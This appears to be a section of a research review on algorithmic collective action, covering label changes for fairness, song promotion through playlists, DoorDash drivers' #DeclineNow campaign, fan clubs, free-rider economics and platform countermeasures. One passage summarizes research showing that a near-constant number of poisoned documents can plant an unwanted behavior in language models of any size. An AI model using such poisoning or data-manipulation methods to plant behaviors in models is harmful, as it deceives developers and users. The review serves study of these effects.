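*Fairness for the People, by the People* (Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for members of a minority group to reduce a classifier's unfairness towards them. A firm can correct the unfairness itself, but this often makes its model less accurate, so it may have little reason to try. Under the proposal, members of the minority relabel their own data, and the firm's training procedure stays the same. In an example from the study's poster, the measure of unfairness fell from 0.13 to 0.03, while the classifier's error stayed at 0.15.

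Members don't have the information needed to make the ideal choice of which labels to change. *Fairness for the People, by the People* therefore proposes three methods of approximating that choice, which can be used with any type of model, and tests them on five real-world datasets.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing erasure. As in the erasure strategy of Hardt and colleagues, members keep their features and change only their labels, to make group membership matter less. But only minority members act, whereas the erasure theorem assumes a random sample of everyone. The study also measures success by group fairness, meaning similar overall outcomes across groups, while erasure requires that removing the information leaves each individual's prediction unchanged. A classifier could approve 40 percent of applicants in both groups even if many of its individual predictions still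 depended on group membership. The results make it more plausible that relabeling can weaken an unwanted association, but they don't test the erasure bound directly.

### Does the fraction or the number matter?

Hardt and colleagues measure a collective's size as a fraction of the population. If that is the right measure, a campaign has to grow in proportion to the platform. One hundred resumes are 0.4 percent of 25,000, so a campaign would need 40,000 resumes to make up the same share of ten million.

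Their theory gives a reason to measure a collective's size as a fraction of the data when the mark already occurs in ordinary data. In the earlier example, where one ordinary resume in 10,000 has the mark, the bound for 90 percent success was about 25 members out of 25,000. On a platform with 25 million resumes, 2,500 ordinary ones would have the mark, and the bound rises to about 25,000 members. If the mark never occurs in ordinary data, the collective has no ordinary marked resumes to outnumber. It needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern, and that number need not grow with the platform.

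Experiments on language models suggest that the effect of altered documents can depend on their absolute number rather than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, covers pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a large collection of text. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents designed to teach an unwanted behavior. Nearly the same number of documents was enough for every model size, although the largest models trained on about 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Further training on clean data weakened the effect somewhat, so a collective might have to keep contributing if a platform regularly retrains on new data.

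This result favors small groups on large platforms. Gauthier and colleagues had raised that possibility for a different reason, which is that more data allows better estimates. The result may not carry over fully to freelancers, who can make only small changes to one genuine resume, whereas an attacker can write whole documents for the purpose.

A follow-up, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), again varies the fraction of training text that is altered. Its experiments mix in gibberish or switches of language at controlled rates and track the effect as training proceeds. In its theory, the exponent relating the effect to the altered fraction differs between regimes, so a result from one setting may not extrapolate to another.

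Hardt and colleagues used the same 25,000 training resumes throughout the resume experiment, so it can't show whether the effect depends on the number of marked resumes or on their share of the training data. Testing this would require keeping the number of marked resumes fixed while adding many more ordinary ones.

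## Recommender systems, gig platforms and the problem of coordination

On many platforms, recommender systems choose the songs, videos or products each person sees. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested whether fans could get a new song recommended by adding it to their own playlists. They simulated the campaign on real playlists, without involving fans or showing the recommendations to listeners.

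### Promoting a song through playlists

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used one million playlists that US Spotify users created between 2010 and 2017, with an average of about 66 songs each. Their model was a public version of one that Deezer, another streaming service, had deployed to all its users. It takes the beginning of a playlist and recommends songs to follow it. They trained it on 980,000 playlists and tested it on 10,000 others, giving it between one and ten songs from each.

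The model turns every song and every sequence of songs into a list of numbers, then recommends a fixed number of songs whose numbers best match those of the playlist so far. A song that just misses this cutoff isn't recommended for that playlist at all. Fans who scatter a song across many different contexts may therefore achieve nothing, because the song can come close to the cutoff in every context without passing it.

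Each simulated member added the song to one playlist and changed nothing else. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner designed two ways of choosing the position:

- Members put the song directly after the rarest song in their playlist. Almost half of the songs in the data occur only once, so a single placement can dominate what the model learns about which song comes next.
- Members find the most common song in their pooled playlists and put the new song directly before it. They then repeat this with the playlists that don't contain that common song. This concentrates the collective's effort on similar contexts.

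Success, S(α), is the share of ordinary playlists for which the model recommends the song. Amplification, S(α)/α, compares how often the model recommends the song with how often the song occurs in the training playlists. The song was new, so it started with no recommendations.

| Position of the song | Amplification at α = 0.02% | At α = 0.1% | At α = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same early position in every playlist (best result) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
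| Random position | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| After the rarest song | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

The highest amplification was about 25. The study's introduction reports this figure for as few as 60 playlists, less than 0.01 percent of the training data, but the detailed results give it for about 250 playlists, or 0.025 percent. An average song that occurred equally often got one fortieth as many recommendations, so its amplification was about 0.6.

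These ratios can make the effect sound larger than it was. If a collective controls 250 playlists and achieves an amplification of 25, the model recommends the song for about 0.6 percent of playlists. That could matter a lot to an unknown musician, but it is far less than the near-complete control that collectives achieved over marked resumes. Placing the song before common songs began to work for collectives controlling more than about 0.1 percent of playlists. At 2 percent, it gave an amplification of about 10, so the model recommended the song for roughly one playlist in five.

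To find the rarest songs, members need to know how often each song occurs in the platform's data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated this from public Spotify stream counts from 2024, although the playlists were at least seven years older. A collective of 1 percent still achieved more than 85 percent of the amplification it would have achieved with full information, and one of 0.1 percent achieved about half.

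The collective's strategy did little harm to other songs or to listeners. Even when the collective held more than 3 percent of the playlists, the new song displaced a relevant recommendation fewer than 15 percent of the times it appeared. The displaced songs ranged from obscure to popular, and no single artist lost much. Members' own recommendations stayed as accurate as before.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the possible value with a song that earns $40 from 10,000 streams and would earn $1,000 if a 25-fold amplification carried over to revenue. This is too generous as a forecast, since most streams may not come from recommendations and listeners can skip a song they don't know. Like the 2023 model, the simulation also has a passive firm and a random sample of users, but real fans of one artist probably have similar playlists. In separate recommender experiments, *Algorithmic Collective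 Action with Two Collectives* found that a group's size mattered more than its composition, though partly mixed groups could do somewhat better than uniform or completely mixed ones.

### Couriers who decline low-paying orders

DoorDash, a US food delivery company, lets its drivers decline any order. Two drivers in Pennsylvania, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, noticed that the app offered declined orders to other drivers for slightly more money. In October 2019 they founded #DeclineNow, a Facebook group that urges drivers to refuse every order paying less than $7. When Bloomberg News published *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* in 2021, the group had 40,000 members and DoorDash's minimum pay per order was $3.

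The drivers in this campaign exploit a pricing rule while it is operating, whereas the collective in the 2023 model tries to change what a program learns. Members said the campaign had raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg News saw "no reliable way to quantify its impact".

The best-known figures come from an informal test by drivers, reported in VICE's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*. Drivers who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, and drivers who chose their orders earned $21.15, each over about nine hours. The test suggests that drivers can earn more by being selective, but it doesn't measure the #DeclineNow campaign's effect on the algorithm, because a driver who picks the better orders would earn more even if DoorDash never raised an offer.

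A simple mathematical model shows who would gain if the drivers are right about the pricing rule. Suppose one order arrives each minute, a delivery takes 30 minutes, and every order starts at $4. The app offers the order to a random waiting driver. After each refusal, it adds 25 cents and again picks a waiting driver at random, possibly the same one. Members refuse any offer below $7, and other drivers accept any price.

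If there are 30 or fewer drivers, at most one is waiting when an order arrives. A member who refuses the order is offered it again until the pay reaches $7. Members make two deliveries an hour and earn $3 more on each, so joining raises their pay by $6 an hour. Other drivers gain nothing from the campaign.

With more drivers, a refused order can go to a non-member, who takes it at the higher price. A member gets the order only if the app draws members 13 times in a row, because it takes 12 refusals to raise the pay to the $7 that members accept. If half of the waiting drivers are members, the chance of this is about 1 in 8,000. If 90 percent are members, it is about 1 in 4, and the non-members who take the remaining orders receive an average of about $1.14 extra. Drivers as a whole always earn more than they would without the campaign, because the same orders get delivered and none pays less,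 but members can end up worse off than non-members.

Gig platforms often have more workers than they need, which is a serious problem for organizers. Working in shifts could help. If 40 of 50 drivers joined and split into two equal shifts, only 30 drivers would be on the road at a time, few enough for members to gain. But shifts would require far more coordination than pressing "decline".

The model also leaves out the company's response. DoorDash told Bloomberg News that deliveries slow down when drivers coordinate to decline offers. The company rewards drivers who accept at least 70 percent of offers. According to VICE, the rewards include being able to work when the app limits the number of drivers. Veena Dubal, a law professor interviewed by Bloomberg News, pointed out that the company can also offer bonuses to new drivers, who don't know about the campaign.

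### Fan clubs and other campaigns

The Algorithmic Collective Action workshop, held in 2025 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, refers readers to a living survey of 30 documented campaigns. In nine of them people share information, for example by rating the clients on a marketplace for small online jobs. In others they act on what they know. Delivery drivers for Amazon hung phones in trees to get ahead in the queue for location-based offers, and a band asked its fans to stream silent tracks to earn royalties. Few of the campaigns involve training data. In one that does, fan fiction writers published irreverent stories to confuse companies that collect text for AI. The survey describes what people attempted and how, but does not estimate how much each algorithm changed.

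Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, give the most detailed account of how large campaigns work. From 2021 to 2023 they followed 43 organizers from 12 Chinese fan clubs that promote pop stars, and they also interviewed 15 ordinary members. Each club had more than 100,000 followers. The organizers estimated that about 10 percent of followers take part in simple daily tasks, such as liking and sharing posts, 3 to 5 percent in complicated tasks, and up to 20 percent in major events.

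Organizers work out how an algorithm behaves by trial and error, then publish illustrated instructions. They try to make each task as easy as possible. Because the phone app required a tap every 20 minutes, one organizer asked fans to boost a video in the morning, when many were at a work computer and could leave it looping. The instructions can be wrong or conflict. Chinese clubs told fans to log out before replaying a video, believing that YouTube counts only a few views per account each day, while international clubs told them to stay logged in.

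Xiao and colleagues documented the effects that organizers believed they had, but did not measure them independently. In one case, a club followed a tip from an employee of the social network Weibo, and its topic trended for about two hours. The organizer took this as proof that the method worked, but no one compared the topic with a similar one that fans had left alone. The platforms' reactions are better evidence that such campaigns can have an effect. Weibo gave entertainment its own trending list in December 2020 after fans had repeatedly pushed celebrities onto the main one, and in 2023 the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays in its rankings. But these campaigns mostly inflate counts that feed directly into a ranking, so they provide little evidence about how many people it takes to change a trained model.

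### Why people would join

One of the ordinary fans said that if she did nothing, other fans would do the work. This free-rider problem is the main obstacle to collective action. The economist Mancur Olson analyzed it in 1965, and Hardt and colleagues adapt his argument to algorithms.

In their version, joining costs c, which may include time, fees or risk. A member receives a benefit equal to the collective's success, S(α). An outsider receives a share γ of that benefit without paying the cost. Joining is worthwhile if

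S(α) − c > γS(α), or equivalently S(α) > c/(1 − γ).

With c = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, joining is better than staying out only if success exceeds 0.4. At a success of 0.3, a member nets 0.1 and an outsider gets 0.15. At 0.8, the member nets 0.6 and the outsider gets 0.4. Once a collective passes the threshold, everyone else has a reason to join and it can sustain itself. Until then, somebody has to compensate early members for their disadvantage, which is 0.05 each when success is 0.3.

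If a rare mark is available, the threshold may be easy to reach. In the earlier example, where one ordinary resume in 10,000 has the mark, the theorem's bound for a success of 0.4 is about four people out of 25,000. The harder problem is γ, the share of the benefit that outsiders receive, because a freelancer who learns about the mark can add it after the classifier has been trained and get the full benefit without having helped. If γ is 0.8 and the cost of joining is still 0.2, joining is never worthwhile, because success would have to exceed 1.

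Fans who promote a singer are an even more extreme case, since every fan enjoys the singer's success equally and γ is 1. Clubs respond by giving participants a reward that only they receive, such as priority for concert tickets. With a reward r, the condition becomes S(α) − c + r > γS(α), so joining is worthwhile at any level of success if r is larger than c. Organizers also use guilt, telling fans that their idol has nobody else. #DeclineNow suspended people who questioned the $7 rule, and some drivers complained of bullying. Dubal thought such shaming might have contributed to any success the group had. These methods may solve the free-rider problem, but they pressure the people the campaign is supposed to benefit.

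Solanki and colleagues note that later research reached more hopeful conclusions than Olson's, finding that a committed core can draw in others and that communities often manage shared resources well. The fan clubs fit this pattern, with a few organizers doing most of the planning.

The free-rider formula treats success as a benefit in itself. In the revenue model of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner described earlier, members earn an average of βS(α) more than they would without platform promotion, where β is the value of being promoted. When the mark's frequency in ordinary data is at most half the collective's size, the planting theorem guarantees a success of at least one half, and therefore an average gain of at least β/2.

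This gain may be overstated because it is measured against no promotion at all. If the original classifier would already have promoted half of the members, even complete success adds only β/2 to their average income. The formula also treats β, the value of promotion, as constant however many people are promoted. When clients have a fixed number of jobs to fill, β would probably fall as more marked resumes reach the top.

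When costs and benefits are measured in money, the condition for joining becomes S(α) > c/(β(1 − γ)). Suppose joining costs c = $20 a month and outsiders get half of the benefit (γ = 0.5). If promotion is worth β = $100 a month, the threshold is again 0.4. If it is worth $30, the threshold is above 1, so even a collective that controls the classifier completely can't repay its members.

### Countermeasures and misuse

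A platform that notices a campaign can delete the altered data, change its rules or retrain its model. In *Who Owns Robustness?*, a talk at the 2025 workshop, Kulynych argued that this arms race "structurally favors the system owner". Five years earlier, Kulynych had helped propose technologies for contesting algorithms from outside, so the criticism comes from someone sympathetic to the aim.

*Test-Time Collective Action* cites research by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues on tools that alter photographs to resist facial recognition. Once a company has copied an altered photograph, the user can't change that copy. The company can wait for a model that resists the alteration, train against the public tool or use photographs from before the tool existed. Large campaigns also can't easily keep their methods secret. Fan clubs publish their instructions to reach as many people as possible, so the platform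 can read them too. Weibo has changed its formula for ranking comments several times, and organizers told Xiao and colleagues that the platform pushes comments that look automated to the bottom.

A firm also has to decide whether a defense is worth the expense. The playlist strategy barely reduced the quality of recommendations, so a streaming service might tolerate it. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner left the firm's possible defenses for later research, and it is unclear how well their strategies would work against a filter. A filter might detect the same new song placed directly after the rarest track in 250 playlists, even though one extra song looks normal in a single playlist.

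Some of these defenses protect the public. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that famous artists could use their strategies to become even more dominant, and that one person with many playlists could act like a collective. On Weibo, celebrity campaigns crowded out public news. A filter that stops such campaigns would probably also stop underpaid workers from using the same technique.

### Alternatives to changing the training data

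Kulynych proposes using the same technical tools for auditing, which means testing a system from outside to expose its faults. For example, an audit could show that a credit scoring system will reject a certain applicant whatever they change, or that a transplant model fails to give a patient priority however ill they become. The platform can't defeat an audit just by filtering its training data. But an audit doesn't change decisions by itself, so it depends on pressure from the public, courts or regulators. Common Ground Workshop's *Taxonomy of Collective Action in Algorithmic Systems* (2026) gives an example from 2020, when Twitter users noticed bias in how the site cropped images and shared their evidence until the company abandoned the algorithm.

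A group can also act while the model is in use. *Test-Time Collective Action* proposes a method for a group to try to correct an image classifier that makes too many mistakes on its members' pictures. The members pool their allowed queries, submit public images to the platform and record its predictions. They train five models to reproduce those predictions, then use these models to compute one faint pattern for each type of image, chosen to push the prediction toward the correct label. Members add the relevant pattern to their own pictures before uploading them.

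In tests on standard image collections, pooling queries closed most of the accuracy gap for the disadvantaged group. Individuals who worked out a separate alteration for each picture needed about 105 to 308 times as many queries in total to reach similar accuracy. Pooling could take fewer queries than acting alone with as few as five to ten contributors, so the method depends more on the number of queries than on the share of the population taking part.

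This removes the need for the platform to retrain on members' data, but the platform and the group can still keep countering each other. In the experiments, the platform returned a confidence score for every possible label, and the model stayed fixed. A company could show only the final label, limit queries or replace the model, and the group might then have to start again. Members also have to know the correct label to pick the right pattern, which is easier for a photograph of a dog than for a disputed judgment about who deserves a loan.

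Users can also give their data to a competitor or a community project whose aims they prefer, which is called conscious data contribution. The recipient wants the data, so it has no reason to filter it out, and a small project may gain more from a few thousand contributors than a large platform loses. The Common Ground Workshop lists two real examples, the migration of academics from Twitter to Bluesky and of queer women from TikTok to RedNote. Both show that groups can move, but people who change platforms may be looking for better company or different rules, and neither example includes a measurement of the effect on any model. Moving also has a free-rider problem, because the first people to leave lose contact with everyone who stays.
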